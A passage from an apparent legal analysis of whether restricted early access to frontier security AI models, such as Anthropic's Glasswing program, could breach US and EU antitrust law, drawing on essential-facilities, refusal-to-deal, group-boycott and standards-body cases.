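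Taladay also cites a Ninth Circuit ruling that a facility is essential only if controlling it gives the power to eliminate competition in the downstream market, here the market for security products. Losing some customers to Glasswing partners would not meet that standard.

### Can an excluded firm get an equivalent?

A ten-person security company can't train its own frontier model. But the Ninth Circuit also requires that the facility be "otherwise unavailable", so a comparable model from another lab would defeat the claim. That requirement is the weakest of the four elements for a withheld model, because rival labs quickly caught up with Mythos Preview.

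A railroad shut out of St. Louis could not expect another bridge within six months, but software changes much faster. Wong-Ervin and colleagues quote an article by Judge Douglas Ginsburg and others, who think that supporters of forced sharing often underestimate a determined rival's ability to work around the facility, especially in fast-moving technologies. Booz Allen's success with a weaker model and good attack software suggests that the AI models of 2026 fit this description well.

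The excluded firm has two decent replies. Other labs' safeguards may have blocked the work it needed to do, and Mythos kept its lead longer on extended attacks carried out without human help. However, *AliveCor* weakens both, because a worse substitute is good enough if it still allows a firm to compete.

A short lead can still do serious harm. In *MCI*, the Seventh Circuit concluded that the jury could find substantial harm because AT&T's refusal came while MCI was starting up. MCI had put off building its network because it did not know whether it would get the connections, and so it entered the market on a smaller scale. The court rejected AT&T's argument that the refusal could not have hurt MCI much, since MCI had been operating for only seven months and already had more orders than it had installed. A security startup that lost its first customers or investors in the summer of 2026 could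 argue that it was harmed in a similar way, since getting the model in October would not necessarily have brought them back.

But this part of *MCI* helps a startup prove only harm, not that the model is an essential facility. MCI could prove that more easily because it could not have built a second local phone network in every city. A startup would have to persuade a court that six months without a substitute is long enough to make a model essential, and the US test sets no minimum period.

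How much a six-month lead matters depends on how many customers choose a vendor during that time and how long they stay. If all customers sign three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates, only a sixth of them choose during the lead. Even if the partners won all of those contracts, outsiders could still compete for the other five-sixths. With one-year contracts, half the customers choose during the lead, but all of them can choose again within the following year. The danger is greatest in a new market, where most customers may buy for the first time in the same few months and then sign long contracts.

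A series of short leads could also add up to a lasting one. If a lab's partners got every new model six months early, outsiders would always be behind, even though no single model was withheld for long. Anthropic has largely removed this problem for approved firms by promising new models to all three of its access tiers. OpenAI has not gone as far, since firms in Daybreak Red need additional approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

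### Which excluded firms compete with the lab?

The doctrine protects a firm only if it competes with the owner of the facility. AliveCor competed with Apple in heart rhythm apps, and MCI competed with AT&T in long-distance service. As under the profit-sacrifice exception, a company that makes code scanners would meet this requirement, but a firm of human penetration testers would not. Hospitals, banks and biology institutes would not meet it either, so most of the organisations that could not get Mythos in April fail this element, regardless of what they lost.

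The testing firm's real competitors are other testing firms that got the model. In St. Louis, the railroads that owned the bridges competed with the railroads that needed them, but Glasswing's partners do not own Mythos. Three of them have invested in Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that they decide who else gets access.

A scanner vendor must also show that the lab denied it access. This is harder when the lab offers a restricted version of the model, such as Claude Fable 5, though the vendor could argue that the safeguards block most of its work.

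US law gives the vendor only limited help with this. The owner of an essential facility must share it "on a nondiscriminatory basis", but the Ninth Circuit does not guarantee competitors access in the most profitable form. What the lab gives its own product matters here too. Apple won partly because it gave developers the same data that its own feature used. A lab could not use that defense if its own scanner used a model without safeguards while rival scanners had to use the model with them.

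### Could the lab share the model?

Supplying one more customer is technically easy if the lab has enough computing capacity. AT&T had to connect MCI's lines to its own equipment, whereas a lab mainly has to approve an account. It is harder to judge whether a lab can do this safely. But Anthropic has admitted applicants under published rules since October, so it would struggle to argue now that it can't safely supply any outsider. Those admissions don't prove that it could have checked thousands of applicants in April.

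A court might therefore find that supply was feasible only to firms with good security. The plaintiff would win a fair review of its application, not automatic access to the model. Somebody would have to oversee those reviews, and Areeda's warning about supervision matters here because a mistake could give a criminal a model that writes exploits. Borrowing from the remedy in St. Louis, a judge could limit the court's role by ordering the lab to write equal terms for its competitors and stepping in only if the lab failed to do so.

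### Europe's strict test

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Dominance under EU law is easier to prove than monopoly power under US law. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) puts the usual minimum market share for dominance at 40%, though a company with a smaller share can sometimes be dominant. Four older cases set the conditions under which a dominant company must supply a competitor.

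In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain would not let a publisher print their weekly programme listings. Each broadcaster sold a guide to its own channels, and nobody sold one that covered them all. The Court of Justice ruled against the broadcasters because their refusal blocked a new product that viewers wanted.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted access to a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only nationwide one in the country. The Court ruled that the network was not indispensable because the publisher could sell its paper by post or in shops, even if those methods were less convenient.

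In *IMS Health* (2004), a company had divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting medicine sales, and drug makers had come to rely on its map. A competitor wanted to use the copyrighted map too. The Court held that the owner of such a copyright might have to license it, but not to a competitor that only wanted to copy what the owner already sold.

*Microsoft* (2007) relaxed these conditions somewhat. Microsoft had withheld information that competitors needed to make their server software work well with Windows, and the EU's lower court upheld the Commission's decision against it. It was enough to show that the refusal limited technical development, so the Commission did not have to identify a particular new product that the refusal had blocked. The court also ruled against Microsoft even though some competitors had survived in small niches.

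The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) turn these rulings into a test. The input must be indispensable to the applicant, with no real or potential substitute. The refusal must also be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the applicant. If the input is intellectual property, the refusal must limit technical development as well.

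An excluded security vendor would probably fail this test for the same reason as in the United States, since another lab's model would normally count as a substitute even if it were less advantageous. A footnote in the Guidelines says the time needed to duplicate an input is relevant, which gives some weight to a six-month wait. But the wait would not help a vendor that could have bought a reasonable alternative in the meantime.

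### Products made for others to use

The strict test applies only when the company developed the input solely for its own use. This limit comes from a dispute between Google and Enel, an Italian energy company whose JuicePass app helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, saying at first that it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later also citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

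In *Alphabet and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google's refusal to let Enel's app work with Android Auto could be an abuse even if the app could manage without the platform. The refusal could be illegal even if Enel and its competitors had kept growing. Because Google had developed Android Auto for outside firms to use, and had not kept it for its own business, it was enough that the platform made the app more attractive to consumers. An American court would almost certainly have rejected Enel's claim on those facts.

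The Guidelines follow this ruling and divide the cases as follows:

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the input | Only for the dominant company's own use | For outside firms to use |
| Importance to the applicant | Indispensable | Need not be indispensable, but its importance counts |
| Effect of the refusal | Can eliminate all effective competition from the applicant | Can hinder competition |

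A model that a lab keeps only for its own staff would fall under the strict test. Mythos Preview is different because Anthropic supplied it to about 50 organisations and set a price for further use. Under the Guidelines, a dominant company may commit an abuse if it develops an input for third parties to use and then denies it to some of them. A limited-access program is close to this case.

A lab could answer that it made the model for a few vetted partners and never opened it to outsiders, as Google had done with Android Auto. European courts have not settled this point. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a legal analysis of the Android Auto case, finds it unclear how to tell whether a company developed a platform for others, and argues against extending the ruling beyond digital platforms. The European Commission's Guidelines read the ruling more broadly and apply a looser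 test to any "input", including services and intellectual property. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a lab could challenge that reading.

If the Commission is right, a dominant lab takes a smaller legal risk by supplying nobody than by supplying 50 partners. A cautious lab might therefore keep its best model for itself, as it might under the American rule on ending supply. That would hurt the partners without helping the excluded firms.

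### What a dominant lab would have to do

The looser test would give European vendors several useful arguments. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a dominant company without a suitable template must develop one within a reasonable time, unless the template would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. The company may charge an appropriate price for it.

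A published application procedure plays much the same role for a withheld model, because it lets a lab admit outsiders without negotiating with each one. Anthropic took six months to move from a hand-picked group to application tiers for Mythos. Under the Guidelines, whether that delay was reasonable would depend on how difficult the work was, how quickly the company could find staff, and whether outside constraints such as regulation slowed it down. Six months might well count as reasonable, since Anthropic had to design background checks and supervise a new kind of risk.

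A dominant company can also break the rules by setting unfair or unclear terms, or by answering requests too slowly. Anthropic's published criteria and target times would be a good defence against such a complaint, even though its Red Team reviews are running late. OpenAI would have more trouble defending itself, because its ecosystem criterion is vague and it doesn't promise prospective Daybreak partners a timetable.

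The firm of human testers has a weak case in Europe too, because the lab does not compete in its market and so has little to gain from driving it out. But Article 102 also forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. In *MEO* (2018), the Court of Justice accepted that this rule can apply even when the dominant company does not compete with its customers. The testing firm could argue that it buys the lab's public models and that the lab gave a better one to an equally trustworthy rival. It would have to show that the difference affected its ability to compete, and the lab could answer that the two firms were not equivalent.

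All of these arguments require the lab to be dominant, and most would fail on that point in 2026 because a lead of a few months is poor evidence of lasting market power. Even a dominant lab could defend a refusal on security grounds, although it would have to prove them. The European rules would matter most if one lab stayed well ahead for years while supplying only some of the firms that depended on its model.

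### Rules for large digital platforms

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which does not require proof of abuse. It imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that control certain listed services such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. By April 2026 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

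In April the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act did not need revision. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes that the Act's list of services will therefore not include generative AI for now. The research centre ICLE points out that new AI companies fall outside the Act, however important they become, if their products fit none of the listed categories. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity.

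The Commission could still regulate some AI products without changing the law. It is considering whether to designate some as "virtual assistants", a category already on the law's list. That might cover a chatbot like ChatGPT, but probably not a security model that a few hundred organisations use through an API. The Commission is also investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Both companies sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, but any new duties would fall on them rather than on Anthropic, which would still decide who gets Mythos.

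So far the law has done more to help AI companies get access than to require them to provide it. In January the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI services and share search data.

The United Kingdom's version, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, is more flexible because it has no fixed list of services. The Competition and Markets Authority can designate a large company as having "strategic market status" in any digital activity and then write rules for that company, which could include a duty to supply competitors on fair terms. The regulator made its first designations in October 2025, for Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google.

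In principle, the regulator could designate an AI lab in the same way. But it would have to look at least five years ahead and find that the lab's market power was substantial and entrenched. A lead that competitors close within months would hardly support that finding.

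## Can the group of partners itself break competition law?

The partners in a limited-access program would probably break US competition law if they agreed among themselves to keep their rivals out. An excluded firm that could prove such an agreement would have a much stronger case than under refusal-to-deal law or the essential-facilities doctrine, because it would not have to show that any single company had a monopoly. But there is no public evidence that the members of Project Glasswing made such an agreement, and a lab that chooses its partners on its own is not taking part in a group boycott.

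### Singh's case against Glasswing

In the weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Singh argued that the project risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate companies. Singh worried that it could count as a group boycott, which might be illegal per se. Members could find and fix flaws before their competitors had the model, and the competitors might be more exposed to attack once everyone could get the model. Singh's examples were Google, which could secure its browser early, and CrowdStrike, whose smaller rivals were left out.

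More than 40 powerful companies were sharing technical data and working methods in private. Singh also worried that this exchange of information could lead them to behave alike in the market, or to settle on methods that outsiders would later have to adopt.

The browser example is weaker than it looks because Apple and Mozilla, which make the main alternatives to Google's browser, also had Mythos Preview. Many smaller browsers, such as Brave and Opera, can use Google's fixes because they are built on the same open-source code. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because CrowdStrike and its rivals sell protection for other companies' systems.

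Singh cites no court rulings. The most relevant rulings depend on who agreed with whom, which Singh discusses only briefly.

### Suppliers, customers and competitors

A recent Texas case about groundwater helps answer this question. A conservation district had ordered large users to pump 30% less, but let them meet the target together. The San Jacinto River Authority signed almost identical contracts with about 80 utilities, which supplied 80% of the county's water. Some would switch to more expensive lake water, and the rest would pay fees to share the cost. Quadvest, one of the utilities, later sued, claiming its contract was an illegal deal between competitors to fix prices and divide the market.

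Judge King (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, ruled for the Authority in *Quadvest, L.P. versus San Jacinto River Authority*, but part of the ruling supports Singh. The trial court had treated the pricing as a decision the Authority made alone, which section 1 does not cover. King disagreed, because a signed contract always has two parties. By the same reasoning, every contract between Anthropic and a partner is an agreement that section 1 covers.

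The rest of the ruling helps Anthropic. King held that the contract was "vertical", meaning between a supplier and a customer, so the per se rule did not apply even if the two also competed elsewhere. In an example King borrowed from a leading antitrust treatise, Chrysler sells Ford a factory that makes windshield wiper blades. The companies compete to sell cars, but in this deal Chrysler is just Ford's supplier.

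Anthropic and Google are in much the same position. They compete to sell AI models, but in Glasswing, Google uses Anthropic's model to find flaws in its own software. King also relied on the fact that Quadvest and the Authority had not been competitors when they signed. Anthropic could not make that argument about Google, because Google already sold competing models in April 2026.

Quadvest challenged only its own contract, so King did not decide whether the 80 utilities had also made an agreement with each other. That question matters more for Glasswing. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and an excluded firm might well sue in California.

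Anthropic's deal to supply CrowdStrike is not in itself an agreement to refuse a smaller vendor. Anthropic can still supply that vendor unless it agreed with CrowdStrike not to. If Anthropic chose its partners on its own, the smaller vendor would have to rely on the law on refusals to deal, and would probably lose.

### When members keep out their rivals

*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) shows the kind of conduct that could put a group of partners in serious legal trouble. The Associated Press (AP) was a news service owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, which shared their stories with each other and could not sell them to outsiders. The board could admit a newspaper without charge if it competed with no existing member. But if a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a fee based on what newspapers in its city had paid AP since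 1900. For a new morning paper in Chicago, the fee would have been more than $400,000.

The Supreme Court held that these rules were illegal. It thought newspapers without AP's stories were at a serious disadvantage even though, as AP pointed out, such papers could buy news from other agencies. AP could still choose its members, as long as it ignored whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

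This is much more generous to an outsider than *AliveCor*, where Apple won partly because AliveCor could have used a less suitable kind of heart data. The cases differ because Apple made its decision alone, while AP's members had agreed to protect each other from competition. If Anthropic had let CrowdStrike and other security vendors vote on which of their competitors could join Glasswing, the arrangement would look a lot like AP's. But as far as is publicly known, Glasswing's partners have no vote.

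A boycott can be illegal even if the excluded firm is very small. Klor's, the plaintiff in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), sold household appliances next door to a Broadway-Hale department store in San Francisco. It alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, to agree with each other and with their distributors not to supply Klor's, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants answered that shoppers could buy from hundreds of other appliance shops. The Supreme Court let Klor's sue anyway, holding that a group boycott is not excused because its victim is too small for its loss to matter to the economy.

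Under *Klor's*, a ten-person penetration-testing firm could have a case if it could prove that larger firms had jointly arranged its exclusion, even if dozens of capable competitors remained.

### Why the per se rule seldom applies

The Supreme Court later limited the per se rule for boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy in bulk, and it expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing or explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 a year.

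The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically, because buying together lowers costs and a cooperative needs rules to work. It reserved the per se rule mainly for groups that have market power or exclusive access to something their rivals need to compete. It also held that the missing hearing was irrelevant to which test applied. So a firm can't base a boycott claim on a lab's lack of an appeal process.

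Even if Glasswing's security vendors had jointly kept out a competitor, a court would therefore look at their power before applying the per se rule. The claim would have been strongest in the first weeks, when nobody outside the program had a comparable model, and weaker once verified defenders could use GPT-5.5.

Courts are just as cautious with other groups that set their own membership rules. In May 2026 a defunct soccer league lost its appeal in the Second Circuit after accusing the sport's US governing body and Major League Soccer of shutting it out of the top divisions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the courts held that the participation rules were not illegal per se, so the league had to prove harm in a properly defined market. It had failed to convince a jury that it had identified such a market.

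*NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) limits the per se rule in another way. Discon removed old telephone equipment for a subsidiary of the phone company NYNEX, which then switched to Discon's competitor, AT&T Technologies. Discon alleged that NYNEX paid AT&T Technologies an inflated price, passed the cost on to telephone customers and got some of the money back in a secret rebate. The Supreme Court held that even this would not be a per se illegal boycott, because the per se rule requires an agreement between direct competitors. The Court noted that in *Klor's* the manufacturers had allegedly agreed with each other as well as with the store.

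The table applies these rulings to some invented agreements.

| Invented agreement | Who agrees | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| A lab supplies a security vendor | Supplier and customer | Rule of reason |
| A vendor joins only if the lab refuses the vendor's rival | Supplier and customer | Rule of reason |
| Several vendors agree to make the lab refuse their rival | Competing customers | Per se rule if the vendors are powerful enough |
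| Two labs agree to refuse the same vendor | Competing suppliers | Per se rule or rule of reason, depending on their power and purpose |

In the second row, the rival loses access because a competitor demanded it. The rival could still win by showing that the agreement reduced competition, for example because the vendor already led the market and customers now have to pay more.

### What would prove that partners acted together?

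The best evidence would be a document that shows partners discussing a particular competitor, such as meeting minutes, a contract clause that gives partners a veto, or a message in which one vendor offers to oppose an applicant if another does too. A plaintiff could also show that Anthropic acted against its own interest. Suppose Anthropic had spare capacity and a qualified vendor offered to pay full price, and Anthropic refused the vendor only after several partners objected. Anthropic would have little reason to turn down the money unless it wanted to please the partners.

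Most of the named partners are large, and they gain when their rivals lack the model. These facts are weaker evidence because both would be true even if Anthropic had chosen the partners without consulting anyone.

Partners may also give Anthropic an opinion of an applicant without joining a boycott. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026), a summary of an article by two of the law firm's antitrust lawyers, proposes that buyers who stop dealing with a supplier are boycotting it only if each buyer's refusal depends on the others refusing too. Applied to Glasswing, this test would not treat two vendors as boycotting an applicant if they separately warned Anthropic about its poor security. It would if each had promised to threaten to leave the program provided the other did the same.

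This test would protect a lot of harmless contact, but it is probably too narrow for a members' club. AP's members had already agreed on rules that let any of them object to a competitor's application, so they didn't have to make promises to each other about each applicant. A standing veto in the partners' contracts could harm competition in the same way.

Without documents, plaintiffs often begin with parallel conduct, meaning that several companies did the same thing at about the same time. Farmers tried this against companies that make and sell seeds and other farm supplies, accusing them of boycotting online sales platforms. A&O Shearman reported that in April the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because the farmers had not adequately described any parallel conduct. A firm left out of Glasswing would find parallel conduct even harder to show, because only Anthropic could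 supply Mythos Preview, so the partners never had an opportunity to refuse it to anyone.

Parallel conduct by labs is easier to imagine. If Anthropic and OpenAI both rejected the same startup, the startup might suspect a deal, though both labs might have had the same good reason, such as poor security or a lack of references. *Trade Associations, Group Boycotts, and the Collective Use of Market Power* (Yun, 2026) examines an advertising dispute that raises the same issue, the social network X's lawsuit against GARM, a coalition of advertisers. X alleges that GARM used standards for "brand safety" to organise a boycott. GARM replies that only some members stopped advertising on X and that each decided for itself.

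Similar admission rules at two labs would therefore be weak evidence of an agreement on their own. The public evidence is mostly against an agreement, because OpenAI was expanding its own program while Anthropic kept Glasswing small. Labs that had agreed on whom to exclude would be unlikely to compete over how many people they let in.

### Is it safe to share vulnerability data?

Companies can break section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. Suppose five security vendors tell each other every month what they plan to charge hospitals. Each can then raise its price with less fear that the others will undercut it.

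According to the think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, exchanging information is riskier when the information is strategic rather than routine, current rather than old, or about an identifiable company rather than an average of many.

Vulnerability data is useful only if it is current and specific. A report of a flaw in a Cisco router, for example, has to name the router and arrive before an attacker finds the flaw. But such a report is rarely strategic, because it does not reveal to Cisco's competitors what Cisco will charge or which customers it will pursue, so sharing most flaws does not harm competition.

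The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from US antitrust law when they exchange information about security flaws and other threats in order to defend against them. It does not permit boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or future competitive plans. Singh's concern about technical data is therefore weaker than the concern about exclusion. However, Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods, so a partner program should not count on the exemption permanently.

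The risk grows when partners discuss their businesses as well as security flaws. Discussing a flaw in an unreleased product can also reveal what a company is about to launch. Security vendors that compare ways of using Mythos might also discuss which features they will build with it, when they will sell them and at what price. If each vendor then avoided building what the others planned, customers could have fewer choices even if no one signed an agreement.

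Sharing lists of each company's unfixed flaws could also weaken competition. A cloud provider that knows its rivals are just as far behind on repairs has less reason to hurry. A vendor might also use a competitor's secret flaws in a sales pitch. That is not collusion, but it would soon make partners less willing to share.

If four partners use the same flawed code, the first to publish a patch shows attackers how to break into the other three, so the partners have a good reason to agree on a release date. That reason would not justify an agreement not to advertise faster repairs. Anthropic could lower the legal risk by reporting each flaw only to the companies that have to fix it, and by keeping sales staff out of partners' technical meetings.

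Using the same model is not in itself an agreement. ITIF cites *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit held that competitors do not conspire just because each independently uses the same pricing software. But in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room prices through a shared algorithm, according to A&O Shearman. Partners that use Mythos to look for bugs are much further from price-fixing than the hotels in either case, though a vendor that used a shared model to set its prices would be closer.

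### Where official guidance stands

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines for companies planning joint projects, but they withdrew them on 11 December 2024. According to ITIF, the agencies said the guidelines were out of step with later court rulings, relied on outdated methods, risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes, and did not deal with technologies such as AI. The agencies told companies to consult the statutes and court rulings instead.

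The old guidelines would have offered Glasswing little protection. Their general safe harbour covered competitors that together held no more than 20% of each affected market, but Glasswing includes the makers of the most popular browsers and phone operating systems, as well as the largest cloud providers. A separate safe harbour protected joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and motivated to do similar work. In April 2026, OpenAI was clearly one such group, but it is hard to name two others.

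An older safe harbour for exchanging information, which the agencies dropped in 2023, would have fitted even worse. It required a third party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and combine figures from at least five companies. Those conditions suit a wage survey, but waiting three months to report a software flaw could leave millions of people open to attack.

On 23 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced Glasswing, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. ITIF wants them to bring back the safe harbours and add wider protection for data that is old, anonymous or combined from many companies. This would help businesses that compare statistics more than it would help partners that report specific flaws to each other.

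The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours stronger enforcement, asked for nearly the opposite. It opposes safe harbours because it expects powerful companies to arrange their business to qualify for them. It also wants any new guidelines to cover agreements that exclude rivals as fully as those that raise prices. The 2000 guidelines covered exclusion much less, and exclusion is what a firm left out of a program would complain about.

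Two of the institute's other proposals would make partner groups easier to challenge. One is a shortened review for "vertical" agreements, those between suppliers and customers, that work like a cartel and have no real benefits. A lab would then gain less than the River Authority did from having its agreement classed as vertical. The other would require companies to prove that their justifications are genuine, and courts to count only benefits in the market where the harm occurs. If an agreement among partners drove small security vendors out of business and raised the price hospitals paid for protection, a court could not excuse the harm on the grounds that people who use a browser at home were now safer. The institute would still let the agencies decide not to sue when an agreement clearly did more good than harm overall.

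ITIF is right that companies need to know what the law allows, especially when they have to repair software quickly. But a safe harbour based on market share would do little for a program whose value comes from including the biggest suppliers. Guidance on what partners may discuss, and on whether they may influence who is admitted, would be more useful.

When the institute filed its comments on 21 May, the agencies had not committed to issuing new guidelines. Guidance to a single company can also be withdrawn. A business review letter officially states whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a plan, and in August the department withdrew one it had given a shareholder advisory firm in 1987.

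### A lawsuit over a different agreement

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in San Francisco's federal district on 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to improve their models more slowly. The case does not allege an agreement about who gets access to the models. The four want to represent other subscribers across the country, and seek triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

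The dispute began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for industry-wide coordination to slow the growth of AI capabilities. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and these replies as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

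Public statements can prove an agreement, but these statements may show only that the executives shared an opinion. An executive who says "I agree with Dario" has not specified how much a lab will slow down or what happens if another lab does not. The complaint's stronger material is its allegation that company representatives had met regularly since July, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they discussed safety.

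The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This inference is weak because a careful company might ask for a waiver to protect conversations it believes are lawful.

The subscribers also allege a different harm from that of a firm left out of Glasswing. They say they pay the same price for models that are improving more slowly than they would under competition. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that they concede the effect has not yet appeared in the products, because models take months to develop. An excluded security vendor complains about an existing model that its competitors can use. A victory for the subscribers would not give the vendor access to that model.

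But a real agreement to slow down could make selective access more harmful, because outsiders might have to wait longer for another lab to match a withheld model.

Levine reported that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies with the complaint, but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court had not approved the case as a class action, and it scheduled the initial case conference for 23 December.

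## What do standard-setting consortia and closed security lists show about membership?

A private group that controls something an industry needs can easily come to protect its own members, even if it exists to keep the public safe. In three famous US cases, companies used technical standards bodies against a competitor, or were alleged to have done so. Most of the safeguards standards bodies now use are aimed at that kind of abuse. The Xen project, which gives selected companies early warning of software flaws, opened its membership to small firms without a court order. These precedents are more useful for deciding how a group should choose its members than for deciding whether a lab has to share a model at all.

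A standard is a shared specification for something like the shape of a plug or the safety features of a boiler. Competitors often write standards together because they know the technology best, but doing so also gives them a chance to keep out a newcomer's product. Yun sees an inherent tension in letting one organisation represent the shared interests of rivals.

### A gas heater without a seal of approval

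The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. An Illinois company twice submitted its ceramic burner for heating houses and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, six of which made burners. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that competitors influenced the tests.

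The seal mattered because gas utilities in the association allegedly refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, which would have made those burners useless to customers. The lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not shown that the public was worse off. The Supreme Court reinstated it because, under *Klor's*, a boycott can be illegal without such proof. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

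Its reasoning rested on the refusal to supply gas. If the association had only withheld its seal, customers could still have bought and used the burner. After *Northwest Wholesale* in 1985, a company in the same position would probably also have to show that the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed.

### A safety letter shaped by a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel before the water gets dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

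According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (Blackmun, 1982), John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME passed the letter to Hardin. Because he treated his reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.

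Hardin wrote that a delay might let the water fall too far. That was misleading, because a device with a delay could still act in time if it was placed high enough on the boiler. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

When Hydrolevel complained, ASME confirmed that the code did not ban time delays, but ASME also added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. ASME later investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sold nearly everything it owned for salvage value before the trial.

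The Court held ASME liable even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. An organisation is liable for officials who act with "apparent authority", meaning outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it. Blackmun reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. He left open how a court should treat an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by safety concerns.

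Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had exposed the nonprofit to triple damages. The penalty was heavy, but ASME had let one person answer on its behalf without review, and then let his ally help handle the complaint.

### A packed vote

Many states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code as law. Its publisher, the National Fire Protection Association, is a private body whose members include manufacturers, insurers and firefighters. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel pipes, called conduit. A maker of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

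Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel business to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 people and the group as a whole recruited 230, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court argument. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and the board rejected an appeal. A jury awarded the plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages before trebling, according to appeals judge Lumbard.

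Allied argued that it was in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members had financial reasons to restrain competition. The Court held Allied liable even though it had followed the association's rules. Following the rules protects a member only if they prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Allied could have argued to the association that plastic conduit was dangerous, as long as it did not pack the meeting with its own voters.

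### Safeguards for standards bodies

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits many of the US organisations that write standards. They must let anyone with a direct and material interest take part, without requiring membership or unreasonable fees. They must also balance the interests of groups such as producers and users. For safety standards, no single group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body. Such a limit would have made Allied's plan much harder to carry out. ANSI also requires a response to each objection and an appeal to impartial people, which Hydrolevel did not get while James chaired the subcommittee.

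The White House budget office has a similar list in Circular A-119, its instruction to federal agencies to use privately written standards where practical instead of writing their own. The office prefers standards bodies that are open and balanced, with due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. This preference gives standards bodies a reason to treat outsiders fairly, since government use makes a standard more valuable.

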